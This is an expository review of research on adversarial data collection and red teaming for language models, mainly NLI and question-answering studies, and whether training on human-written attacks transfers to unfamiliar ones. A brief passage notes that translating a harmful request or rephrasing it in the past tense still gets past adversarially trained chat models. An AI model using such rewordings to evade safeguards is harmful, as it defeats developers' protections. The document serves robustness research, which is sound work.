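# Does training on human-written adversarial examples protect a model against unfamiliar attacks?

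## The question and how transfer is measured

In adversarial data collection, researchers pay people to write inputs that a particular language model gets wrong, let them see the model's answers as they work, and then retrain the model on what they wrote. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, trace the idea back to at least 2013, though it came into wide use only towards 2020, mostly in research on reading comprehension and detecting offensive messages. Developers of chat models now do something similar, called red teaming. The attacks they use are often jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers the developer trained the model to refuse.

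Retraining a model on human-written adversarial examples usually makes it better at resisting similar inputs. Whether it also resists inputs unlike those in its training data is harder to answer, and depends heavily on which inputs are tested and what the model is compared with.

### One round of collection

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which describes the MultiNLI dataset, defines three labels. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if neither holds. MultiNLI used standard data collection, in which crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, with no model to fool.

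In the adversarial version, the writer tries to produce an example that a model mislabels. Suppose, as an invented example, that the premise is "The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven every day except Sunday, when it stays shut", and the writer has to contradict it. She tries "The bakery never opens." The model correctly labels this a contradiction, so she earns no bonus and tries again with "The bakery sells bread seven days a week." The model labels this an entailment, perhaps because the word "seven" appears in both texts. Other workers agree that the pair is a contradiction, so the writer gets her bonus and the pair goes into the dataset. At the end of the round, the researchers retrain the model on everything collected so far. In the next round, the writers try to fool the retrained model, and the trick with "seven" may no longer work.

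Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three such rounds in *Adversarial NLI*. Writers saw the probability that the target model (the one they were trying to fool) gave each label. They had five tries per premise in the first round and ten in the later ones. Two verifiers had to agree with the writer, and a third settled disputes. Confirmed model errors made up 18% of the examples in the first round and between 8% and 9% in the next two, so the model became harder to fool. The training set includes attempts that the model answered correctly, but the test sets contain only confirmed failures, which affects everything measured on this dataset.

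The other main task used for testing is extractive question answering, in which the model answers a question about a passage by selecting part of its text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 100,000 such questions on Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

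Researchers score these answers in two ways. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City". The exact match score is 0. P is 2/3 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.8, or 80%. Bartolo and colleagues counted an exchange as a win for the model if its F1 was above 40%, so that an extra word like "City" would not make it lose. Work on offensive messages uses the same formula with messages in place of words. P is then the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and R is the share of offensive messages that the model flags.

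### Better reading, or familiar attacks

The case for adversarial data starts from a flaw in ordinary training data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that crowdworkers' hypotheses often contain clues to their own labels. Contradictions tend to contain negation, for instance, and a classifier can use such clues to pick the right label without seeing the premise. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "never" or "not" will do well on test data from the same source. It will also label "The bakery never opens" correctly, so the writer of that sentence gets no bonus. Writers who want the bonus move away from examples that the shortcut solves, so the shortcut should work less often on the new training data.

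Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, describe the hope that models trained on harder data will rely less on superficial patterns and so be less brittle. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argue that repetition should help because each retraining stops some tricks from working, so writers have to look for new ones. After enough rounds, the data should cover most of what the task involves. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a public platform around this expectation, which they call a "virtuous cycle".

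Alternatively, the model may learn the attacks it was shown and little else. If a hundred writers discover that numbers confuse the target model, and a third of the new training data depends on numbers as a result, the retrained model will do better on numbers. It may have learned to interpret them correctly, or it may have learned only that a number shared between premise and hypothesis signals a contradiction. That superficial pattern would be unreliable on examples that weren't written to fool a model. In either case, the model will not have improved on inputs that are difficult for other reasons.

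Wallace and colleagues are generally sympathetic to the method, but they acknowledge that it could push writers towards unnatural examples or a narrow set of oddities and so make the data less diverse. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing test examples because a model fails on them can leave out skills that the task requires but that model already has. A training set chosen in the same way would have the same gap.

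*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that larger chat models are still vulnerable after adversarial training to exploits as simple as translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense.

### Four kinds of unseen test

To tell these readings apart one needs test data of a kind absent from training, and "unseen" can mean several things.

New human attacks differ least from the attacks used in training. People write fresh inputs against the retrained model or a related one. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trains on a fixed batch of past attacks, then measures accuracy on batches created after training. The task and interface stay the same, and often the pool of workers does too. Nie and colleagues used some writers' work only for the test sets, so that a model could not score better by having learned those writers' habits.

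Challenge sets are fixed tests of a particular skill or known weakness, such as handling antonyms, negation or misspelt words. A good score is evidence about that skill. Kiela and colleagues caution that these sets are often too small to detect real differences between models and that scores on them can be unstable.

Out-of-domain test data consists of ordinary questions from another source, for example biomedical articles or school textbooks when the training passages came from Wikipedia. Nobody wrote these questions to fool a model. A model should therefore improve on them if it has become better at reading, but not if it has only learned to recognise traps. Researchers sometimes count the reading dataset DROP among their out-of-domain tests, but Bartolo and colleagues point out that its makers collected it with a model in the loop, so a gain on DROP may be a gain on attacks.

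Tool-assisted and automated attacks differ from unaided human attacks in who or what produces the input. In a tool-assisted attack, a person uses software that shows which words most affect the model's output and suggests replacements. In an automated attack, an algorithm or another model produces the input. Studies of these attacks often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that make the model fail, so lower is better.

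*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a current test of chat models, groups attacks into families by the mechanism that gets past the model's safeguards. Its makers do not publish the attack set, which makes it harder to train for the test. Grouping attacks into families allows a stricter procedure than a random split, which would leave close variants of every test attack in the training set. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a study of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, removes one family from the training and validation data, tests on that family, and repeats this for each of four families.

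### The transfer gain and its baseline

Let E be a test set. Take two copies of the same model, train one on n adversarial examples and the other on n standard examples, and keep everything else equal. The transfer gain on E is

G(E) = (accuracy on E after adversarial training) − (accuracy on E after standard training).

For question answering, EM or F1 takes the place of accuracy. The second term is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion. Here are some invented numbers for a single test set:

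| Extra training data | Accuracy on E |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| 1,000 standard examples | 70% |
| 1,000 adversarial examples | 66% |

The model trained on adversarial examples scores 6 points higher than the model with no extra data, but 4 points lower than the model with the same amount of standard data. The 6-point gain mixes the effect of writing examples to attack a model with the effect of having 1,000 more examples of the task, so someone deciding how to instruct a team of writers needs the second comparison.

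In real data, the choice of baseline can change whether adversarial examples appear to help or hurt. In a randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues, the language model BERT had an exact-match (EM) score on SQuAD of 32.5 with no extra data, 47.6 with added questions that had fooled it, and 57.0 with the same number of standard questions added instead. The effect of the adversarial data is +15.1 points compared with no extra data, but −9.4 points compared with the standard questions.

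G also varies with E, sometimes by a lot. Nie and colleagues replaced some ordinary NLI data with adversarial data, keeping the training set the same size. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, rose 27.5 points on first-round attacks, from 45.1% to 72.6%, but barely changed on SNLI, an older dataset of ordinary examples, where it went from 92.5% to 92.3%. Neither result strictly measures transfer, because the training data included both first-round attacks and SNLI examples.

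Two datasets with the same number of examples can also differ in cost. *Adversarial NLI* reports that each confirmed failure took an average of 199 seconds of work in the first round and 355 in the second, and acknowledges that ordinary collection is probably cheaper. With equal budgets, the adversarial side would have fewer examples and, most likely, a smaller gain.

### Why target models start at zero

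A target model scores zero, or close to it, on the attacks selected to fool it, because an example enters the test set only if the model got it wrong. The score is therefore of little use as a measure of ability. Bowman and Dahl remark that any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test consisting of those mistakes. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, the target model, a version of BERT, scored 0.0% on the test set, where blind guessing would have scored 33%. RoBERTa, with no adversarial training, scored 47.6%.

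It follows that almost any change to the target model will raise its score. The chance that a changed model gets one of these examples right is

1 − (the probability that it is wrong, given that the original was wrong),

and that is above zero unless the two models make exactly the same errors. Bartolo and colleagues measured how far above. They retrained their three target models on the same data as before and changed only the random elements of training, such as the order of the examples. On questions that had held the originals to an EM of 0.0, the retrained copies scored 10.7, 19.7 and 15.7. They had learned nothing new.

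The same experiments show how much this can distort a result. After training on 10,000 questions that had fooled BERT, a fresh copy of BERT reached an EM of 37.4 on held-out questions from the same collection. BERT trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions scored 15.6 on the same test, so the gain over standard data is about 22 points. Measured from the original model's score of zero, the gain would appear to be 37 points. The 22-point gain is still large, but it applies to attacks of a familiar kind.

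Scores of zero can even put models in the wrong order. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), a study of offensive messages, the model retrained after one round had an F1 of 32.1 on the third round's attacks, and the model retrained after two rounds had 0.0. The second model scored zero because it was the one the writers were attacking in round three, not because the extra training had ruined it.

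A standard-data baseline reduces this problem without removing it, because the baseline model may be closely related to the target. RoBERTa models were the targets in the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and RoBERTa trained only on standard data scored 26.1% and 27.1% on those rounds, worse than guessing. Any gain over that baseline is partly a recovery from a score that was low because the test examples were selected to fool RoBERTa. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a range of models and found that adversarially collected tests were harder for all of them, with signs that the target model's performance fell most. They had only two such datasets and say the evidence is thin. They advise evaluating many different models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model used to select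 it. The safest tests of transfer are therefore those whose examples were selected without a target model.

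## A randomised trial in question answering

Early in 2021, Kiela and colleagues wrote that adversarially collected data had improved models regardless of which model the writers had attacked. The studies behind that statement compared datasets written by different people, often about different passages and for different pay, so an adversarial dataset might have done well only because its writers were more careful. Later that year, Kaushik and colleagues, a team that included Kiela, removed most of these differences by randomly assigning people to write either standard or adversarial questions. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse on ordinary questions from new sources, than models trained on the same number of standard questions.

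### Writers, passages and pay

The writers worked from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, which usually summarise the subject and so contain plenty of facts to ask about. The passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia text containing the answer. The researchers kept the roughly 23,100 question-answer pairs whose passage was the opening of an article, and sampled 10,000 passages for the trial. They also used the 23,100 pairs to train BERT and ELECTRA, a slightly stronger model of the same generation, as target models. On held-out questions of the same kind, BERT had an EM of 73.1 and ELECTRA 74.2.

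The trial involved 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The writers were randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA, or to write with no model. All three groups had the same pool of passages and nearly identical instructions. They wrote five questions per passage and marked the answer to each in the text. Other workers then checked a sample of the results.

Every writer earned $0.75 per passage, or about $15 an hour. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, defined as an F1 below 40%. A writer who fooled the model with all five questions on a passage doubled their pay for it.

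The trial assigned writers to groups at random, so any systematic difference between the groups' questions must come from the adversarial set-up. That set-up included both the model's answers and the bonus, and the trial can't separate their effects. This matters little in practice, since people who commission attacks normally provide both.

### Matching the training sets

The researchers included equal numbers of successful attacks and standard questions from each passage. Writers fool a model more easily on some passages than on others, so without this matching the two sets would have covered the passages in different proportions.

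Suppose people wrote five questions about a passage to try to fool BERT, and two succeeded. The "fooled" training set gets those two questions, and the "random" set gets two chosen at random from the same five. The standard set gets two of the five questions that someone wrote about the passage without trying to fool a model. Passages on which nobody fooled BERT contribute no questions to any set. This procedure produced three sets of roughly 11,000 questions each for BERT and three of over 14,000 each for ELECTRA.

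The "random" set makes it possible to split the effect of adversarial data in two. If each word stands for a model's score after training on that set, then

fooled − standard = (random − standard) + (fooled − random).

The first bracket is the effect of asking people to attack a model, and the second is the effect of then discarding the attacks that failed.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each of the six sets, repeating every run ten times and averaging the scores. They also trained each model on the original 23,100 questions alone and on those questions combined with each of the new sets.

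### Gains on other adversarial questions

The easiest test used held-out trial questions that had fooled BERT. RoBERTa's EM on them was 49.2 after training on the "fooled" set, 48.0 after the "random" set and 42.0 after the standard set. Of the 7.2-point gain, 6.0 points came from asking people to attack and only 1.2 from keeping only the successful attacks. These attacks came from the same collection as the training data, so this test provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

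The three adversarial sets that Bartolo and colleagues had published the year before offered a better test. Other workers had written those questions to fool a different model in each set. The table shows how much higher RoBERTa scored when trained on questions that fooled BERT than when trained on the matching standard questions. BiDAF is a reading model that predates BERT.

| Target model of the test set | Lead in EM, new questions only | Lead in EM, original data added to both |
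| --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| BERT | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The lead on the RoBERTa set is partly suspect because its writers were attacking a RoBERTa model. The 6.3-point lead on the BiDAF set is better evidence because BiDAF is a much more distantly related model. This lead indicates that something learned from one group's attacks on one model carries over to a different group's attacks on a different model.

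ELECTRA benefited less. Training on the "random" set collected against BERT gave it an EM of 14.8 on the RoBERTa test set, about 3 points more than standard data did, but the difference was no longer significant once the original data was added to both training sets. Questions written against ELECTRA gave it no advantage over standard questions on these tests. This case is closest to ordinary practice, where developers collect attacks on a model to retrain it.

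### Losses on ordinary questions

The trial's ordinary questions came from a collection built for a competition. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Competitors trained models on six of the datasets, and the organisers tested the models on the other twelve. Kaushik and colleagues used a different twelve, made up of the six training datasets and the six that competitors could use during development. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

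| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Passages | Passage length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 137 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 232 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | 153 |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 243 |
| RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | 30 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | 599 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Web pages | 784 |
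| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web pages | 749 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Science articles | 248 |
| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots | 681 |
| RACE | School examiners | English exams | 349 |
| TextbookQA | Textbook authors | Science textbooks | 657 |

The sets differ in subject and in how their questions were written. The NewsQA question writers saw only an article's headline and summary. For DuoRC, one group wrote questions from a film's plot summary on Wikipedia and another looked for the answers in a different summary of the same film, so question and passage often use different words. A model that has only learned to match words will struggle with these questions.

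On nine of the twelve sets, BERT scored significantly higher after training on standard questions than after training on questions that had fooled it. The paper reports a gap of more than 10 EM points on six sets, but its results table shows one on seven. On BioASQ, for example, BERT scored 35.1 after standard training and 23.5 after adversarial training, so it got a third fewer answers exactly right. Results were similar for the other models and training sets.

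Adversarial data made almost no difference on Natural Questions. RoBERTa had an EM of 48.1 after training on the "random" set collected against BERT and 47.9 after standard training. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the trial's passages came from Natural Questions, so it is the most familiar of the twelve test sets. The adversarial data did worst on the test sets least like the passages it was written about, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that it teaches reading in general.

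### Why DROP is an exception

Adversarial training often helped on DROP, one of the twelve sets. RoBERTa trained on the "random" set collected against ELECTRA scored about 7 points higher on DROP than RoBERTa trained on standard questions. ELECTRA also did better on DROP after adversarial training, but BERT did not.

DROP is itself an adversarial dataset. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran BiDAF in the background while crowdworkers wrote questions, and accepted only those it answered incorrectly. They chose passages with many numbers, mostly summaries of American football games and history articles, and showed the crowdworkers examples of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. One passage lists a series of field goals, and BiDAF named the wrong player when asked which kicker kicked the most.

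About two thirds of the answers in the original DROP are numbers, many of which aren't in the passage and have to be calculated. Fisch and colleagues removed the questions whose answers weren't in the text, so the version in the trial contains less arithmetic. It still has the number-heavy passages, and questions like the one about the kicker, where the answer is a name but the reader has to count to find it.

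A gain on DROP could therefore have two explanations. Adversarial training may help with any question written to defeat a model, or it may help with numerical questions in particular, because writers in the trial also turned to those. Either explanation would make DROP a poor example of ordinary out-of-domain data. Without DROP, there is very little sign in the trial that training on adversarial questions improved performance on ordinary text more than training on standard questions did.

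### Failed attacks were useful too

Models trained on the "random" sets typically outscored models trained on the "fooled" sets, both on the test sets from Bartolo and colleagues and on the MRQA sets. This is surprising because one would expect the questions that fooled a model to be the most valuable for training. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model explains their results better than success in fooling it does.

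One possible reason is error in the data. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled. Suppose that 4% of questions have a wrong answer marked, that the model "fails" on all of these, and that it also fails on 20% of the sound questions. The share of faulty questions among the apparent successes is then

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.20) ≈ 17%,

about four times the share among all questions. These numbers are invented, and checking removes some of the errors, but selecting on failure will always push in this direction.

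There is some evidence that adversarial questions are harder to check. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, also assigned crowdworkers at random to write standard or adversarial questions, this time multiple-choice. Five other workers then answered each question, and the researchers compared two of those five answers, picked at random, with the writer's. Both matched the writer's answer on 68.7% of the standard questions and 62.7% of the adversarial ones. Some of that gap will reflect harder questions rather than mistakes.

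Hard training examples may do harm even when their answers are right. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies a model that handles both images and text. Like the models in the trial, it was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers. The paper reports that the model's accuracy on out-of-domain data was notably lower when hard examples made up 13.5% of the training data than when there were none. The hard examples also caused much larger changes to the model at each step, so a small number of them could dominate training. Nobody had written them as attacks, but a set made up only of questions the model fails on would presumably have the same problem in a stronger form.

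The result may not hold for other ways of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) trained a small language model this way on maths problems of varying difficulty and tested it on 15 harder ones, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The model trained on the hardest problems solved six (40.0%), while the untrained model and one trained on a random selection each solved five (33.3%). A difference of one problem is very weak evidence.

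Whatever the reason, discarding failed attacks is expensive. At the trial's rates each question cost $0.15 in base pay, and each success another $0.15. If a share p of the questions fool the model, a successful one costs

0.15/p + 0.15 dollars.

With p at one in five, that comes to $0.90, six times the price of a standard question. Keeping the failures too would have lowered the cost per usable question to $0.18 and, based on the trial's results, would usually have produced a better model.

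### Adding the original data

Few developers would train a model on adversarial questions alone. Kiela and colleagues had advised mixing them with ordinary data, since attacks differ so much from a model's usual inputs. The trial tested this by adding the original 23,100 questions to each of the new sets.

The mixture helped models trained on adversarial data catch up with those trained on standard data. The two now performed comparably on more of the MRQA sets than before, and a few of the gaps changed direction. Some of this is dilution, because two thirds of the combined training data was now identical on both sides and there was less to make the models differ.

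Mixing adversarial questions with the original training data still hurt performance in some cases. On SearchQA, BERT had an EM of 11.3 after training on the original data alone. Adding the standard questions raised this to 13.6, adding the "random" questions left it almost unchanged at 11.2, and adding the "fooled" questions lowered it to 8.7.

RoBERTa trained only on the original data beat both the "fooled" and the standard versions on eight of the twelve MRQA sets. The original data was about twice as large, but a model trained on a portion cut to the same size still beat both on five. So in this trial, standard crowdsourced questions were better training data than adversarial ones, but not the best available.

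The original questions were Google searches by people who hadn't seen the passage containing the answer, whereas every writer in the trial had it on the screen. The questions in seven of the twelve MRQA sets were also independent of the passage. That may be why training on search queries prepared RoBERTa so well for these sets, though the trial had no condition designed to test this.

### The questions writers stopped asking

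To see how the attacks differed from ordinary questions, Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in the three equal-sized development sets for BERT.

| First word | Standard | Random | Fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

The "fooled" set had two thirds fewer questions beginning with "when" than the standard set. As the middle column shows, writers trying to fool BERT asked 45 fewer, and selecting the successful attacks removed another 53. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names. Writers could see this from its answers, and they moved on to other questions because these earned them no bonus. Writers attacking ELECTRA also asked more "what" questions than the standard group did.

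This is a plausible explanation for the losses on ordinary data. Many everyday questions ask for a person or a date, and a model trained on the "fooled" set sees far fewer of them. The bonus gave writers no reason to write questions BERT could already answer. But the version of BERT trained on their questions started again from the general-purpose model, without the 23,100 questions that had taught the target model to find dates and names, so it had to learn those skills from a dataset with few examples of them. This would also explain why adding the original data narrowed the gaps.

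The evidence on numerical questions is weaker. The researchers sorted 100 questions from each set by type and found that 7 of the standard questions required numerical reasoning, against 18 in the "random" sample and 11 in the "fooled" one. The difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance. Numerical questions were also less common among the successful attacks than in the "random" sample, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers were what fooled BERT. At most, the counts support the claim that people trying to fool a model write numerical questions more often than people who aren't.

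Random assignment establishes that the adversarial set-up changed both the mix of questions and the scores, but not that the change in mix caused the change in scores. Testing that would require reweighting the adversarial set to match the standard set's proportions of "who", "when" and "what" questions, then training on it again. If the losses on BioASQ and the other datasets disappeared, the mix caused them, and a developer could fix the problem by asking writers for a quota of each type. If the losses remained, the cause would have to be something about the individual questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to a quota, asking writers to do more than fool the model, for example by requiring variety.

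### One round, one task, older models

The trial ran for a single round, so the writers never faced a version of BERT retrained on their attacks and could keep using any trick that worked. Wallace and colleagues replied that the advantage of adversarial data appears only over many rounds, and ran twenty to test this.

The trial also covered only one task, extractive question answering on short Wikipedia passages. The study by Sugawara and colleagues used passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles and graduate admission exams. Its adversarial group wrote questions to fool a model called UnifiedQA, which scored 72.4% on the standard questions and 27.1% on the adversarial ones. Eight versions of other models, which the writers had not targeted, fell from an average of 81.6% to 67.4%, while human accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. Questions written to fool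 one model thus tend to be hard for others across many kinds of writing, which fits the gains on adversarial test sets in the earlier trial. But Sugawara and colleagues were studying what makes a good benchmark and, unlike Kaushik and colleagues, did not compare the two kinds of question as training data.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current language models. Other work on adversarial questions has continued, such as *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), in which a program writes the questions. The age of the models could matter a good deal. BERT and RoBERTa had to learn how to answer questions from roughly 11,000 examples, so they failed to learn whatever those examples lacked. A current model can find a date in a paragraph before fine-tuning, and may keep that ability even if the new data contains few dates. The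 losses on ordinary text might therefore be smaller today. The gains on unfamiliar attacks might also be smaller, but neither change can be estimated from the trial.

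## Twenty rounds of collection on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues accept that one to three rounds of adversarial collection can fix some kinds of error without improving performance on ordinary data. They argue that so few rounds can't be expected to do more, because writers tend to look for a new weakness only after retraining has fixed the last one. To test this, they ran twenty rounds of adversarial collection for natural language inference (NLI). Training on the adversarial data eventually worked better than training on standard data, but only on tests about the passages the adversarial data was written for.

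### Three groups of writers

Twenty rounds on a large dataset would have been very expensive, so the study used only ten passages as premises. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about them in three parallel arms. In the first, writers had no model to fool. In the second, they attacked a model that stayed the same throughout. In the third, they attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round on the examples collected so far.

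Each arm produced 550 hypotheses per round, and other workers checked the labels. After twenty rounds, each arm had 11,000 hypotheses, or about 1,100 per passage. The adversarial training sets in the single-round trial were of similar size but covered thousands of passages, with at most five questions on each. The twenty-round study therefore covers very little text, but in far more depth than a normal dataset would.

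The fixed-model arm separates two effects that the earlier trial could not. If attacking any model is enough to improve the data, the second and third arms should do equally well. If writers need to attack a model that changes, the third should do better.

For the main test, experts wrote roughly 1,000 new examples about the same ten passages, without using a model. Nobody chose the examples for having fooled RoBERTa or any other model, so no target model starts at zero, and the test is fairer to the standard arm than a set of attacks would be.

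### The lead changes after four rounds

For the first four rounds, until each arm had 2,200 hypotheses, standard data produced the better model. The updated-model arm then moved ahead, and after twenty rounds its model made 26% fewer errors on the expert test than the model trained on standard data.

The early results match those of the single-round trial. If the experiment had ended after round one, or even round three, standard data would have appeared better.

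The 26% is a relative figure. RoBERTa trained on the updated-model data scored 84.4%, so it got 15.6% of the examples wrong. If that is 26% fewer errors than the standard arm made, the standard arm's error rate was

15.6% / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 21.1%,

which gives an accuracy of about 78.9%. The gain is thus about 5.5 percentage points. People scored 93.2% on the same test, 14.3 points above the standard arm, so twenty rounds of attacks closed a little under two fifths of the gap.

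Wallace and colleagues also trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three datasets to see whether the advantage depended on RoBERTa. ALBERT scored 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. This order fits the argument, but the updated-model data beat the standard data by only 2.7 points, or 16% fewer errors. Some of the adversarial data's value may have been specific to RoBERTa's weaknesses. ALBERT was also the stronger model, so it had fewer errors to remove. With the standard data alone, it scored about 4.2 points higher than RoBERTa, not much less than RoBERTa gained from twenty rounds of attacks.

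The ALBERT figures split the 2.7 points into 1.5 for attacking a fixed model and 1.2 for updating it. Neither part is very secure. When two models take the same test of n examples and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

√(d / n).

If d were 10%, which is a guess, this would be 1 point with 1,000 examples. A difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance, while one of 5.5 almost certainly isn't. The results are therefore good evidence that the whole procedure beat standard collection on this test, at least for RoBERTa. But ALBERT's results are only weak evidence that updating the model was necessary.

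### More varied examples

The proposed explanation is that the adversarial arms covered more of the task. Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial hypotheses were harder and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure than the standard ones. The adversarial hypotheses also contained fewer annotation artifacts, the clues that let a classifier guess a label from the hypothesis alone.

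This is evidence against the worry that writers paid to fool a model will produce only a few odd kinds of example. In the single-round trial, for instance, writers wrote fewer "when" questions. Retraining the model between rounds presumably limits this narrowing, because a trick that everyone uses in one round tends to fail in the next.

The measures do not establish that variety caused the better scores, because the arms also differed in difficulty and artifacts. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), a study of German hate speech with four rounds of collection, provides stronger evidence. The first round was ordinary adversarial collection, and in later rounds the writers received various kinds of help. The researchers drew 800 examples from each round and 800 from a mix of all four, then added each sample separately to the same existing training data.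 Over ten repetitions, the mixed sample produced by far the best results. The samples were the same size, so the benefit must come from their content. But the rounds differed mainly because the researchers changed the collection method, so the result supports mixing methods as much as running more rounds.

### No gain outside the ten passages

Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on two existing datasets unrelated to the ten passages. HANS is designed to catch models that treat shared words as proof of entailment. Such a model would accept that "The judge near the lawyer smiled" implies "The lawyer smiled". MNLI-mismatched is the part of MultiNLI's test data taken from kinds of text that are absent from its training data. On both datasets, the models from all three arms scored about the same as each other and as the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new data.

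This matters more for transfer than the 26% does. If twenty rounds had made RoBERTa better at NLI in general, its score on HANS should have improved somewhat, because HANS tests a weakness that people attacking an NLI model would probably find. MNLI-mismatched is a less sensitive test because RoBERTa has little room to improve on ordinary NLI examples.

The models may have learned more about the passages without getting better at inference. After 1,100 hypotheses about the single premise of the invented bakery that closes on Sundays, for example, a model could have memorised that anything implying Sunday opening is a contradiction. Writers who have to keep finding new angles will bring up more of the facts in a passage, so their data would prepare a model better for an expert's questions about that passage but would not help with a passage about a railway. Alternatively, the model may have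 learned some general skills but had too few settings to practise them in, with only ten passages. Expert questions about an eleventh passage would help distinguish between these explanations.

The study therefore counters only part of the single-round finding by Kaushik and colleagues, who reported that adversarial data did worse than standard data on ordinary questions from new sources. After twenty rounds, adversarial data did better on questions that nobody had written as attacks, which is evidence that it teaches models more than how to handle attacks. But those questions were about familiar text. On unfamiliar text, adversarial data did only about as well as standard data, and even that improvement on the single-round result may have little to do with the number of rounds. The starting model could already do NLI, whereas the models that lost most in the single-round trial had to learn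 question answering from the new data alone.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a study of online hate speech, gives a more hopeful result. Trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries over four rounds. Models from later rounds were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a challenge set that tests specific skills in detecting hate. These gains may have generalized further because the entries weren't tied to a few fixed passages. But the later models also trained on more data, and no parallel group wrote entries without a model to attack, so the improvement can't be credited to the attacks alone.

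### Can progress continue?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much repeated rounds can improve a model in principle. In their basic set-up, writers find all the current model's errors, the next model trains on a mixture of the original data and every error found so far, and the final answer is a majority vote of all the models.

Suppose first that each model learns its training data perfectly. Then no model repeats an earlier one's mistake, no two models are ever wrong about the same example, and a vote among three is always right. Real models don't learn perfectly. If each gets a share ε of its training data wrong, three rounds can reduce the error of the vote to the order of ε², provided the original data resembles the examples of interest. The paper then proves that further rounds may not help. In the worst case the error stays at or above

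ε² / 8

however many rounds follow, because later models, trained on a growing pile of hard cases, can forget easy ones that earlier models got right. In simulations on the NLI dataset SNLI, the error also levelled off above zero, although the researchers had kept only examples that an existing model could answer correctly.

This doesn't contradict the twenty-round experiment. The theory assumes unlimited data in each round, and 550 hypotheses fall far short of that, so the theory's three rounds could correspond to many real ones. The floor is also low, at about 0.3% if ε is 15.6%, the error rate of the best RoBERTa model.

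The result on label noise matters more in practice. If some examples effectively have random labels, every model will get many of them wrong, and writers searching for errors will keep adding them to the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of such examples exceeds ε, they can become a substantial part of the training data. People got nearly 7% of the expert test wrong, which suggests that NLI has a fair number of examples that are disputable or easy to misjudge. As the model improves, its genuine errors become rarer but disputed examples do not, so checking labels becomes more important.

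### The price of twenty rounds

Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as a standard one. The 11,000 hypotheses in the updated-model arm therefore cost about as much as 22,000 standard hypotheses, but the experiment had no arm of that size. With only ten passages, the second 11,000 standard hypotheses might well have been repetitive, so adversarial collection could still have produced the better model for the same money. With new passages to write about, the additional standard hypotheses would probably have helped more.

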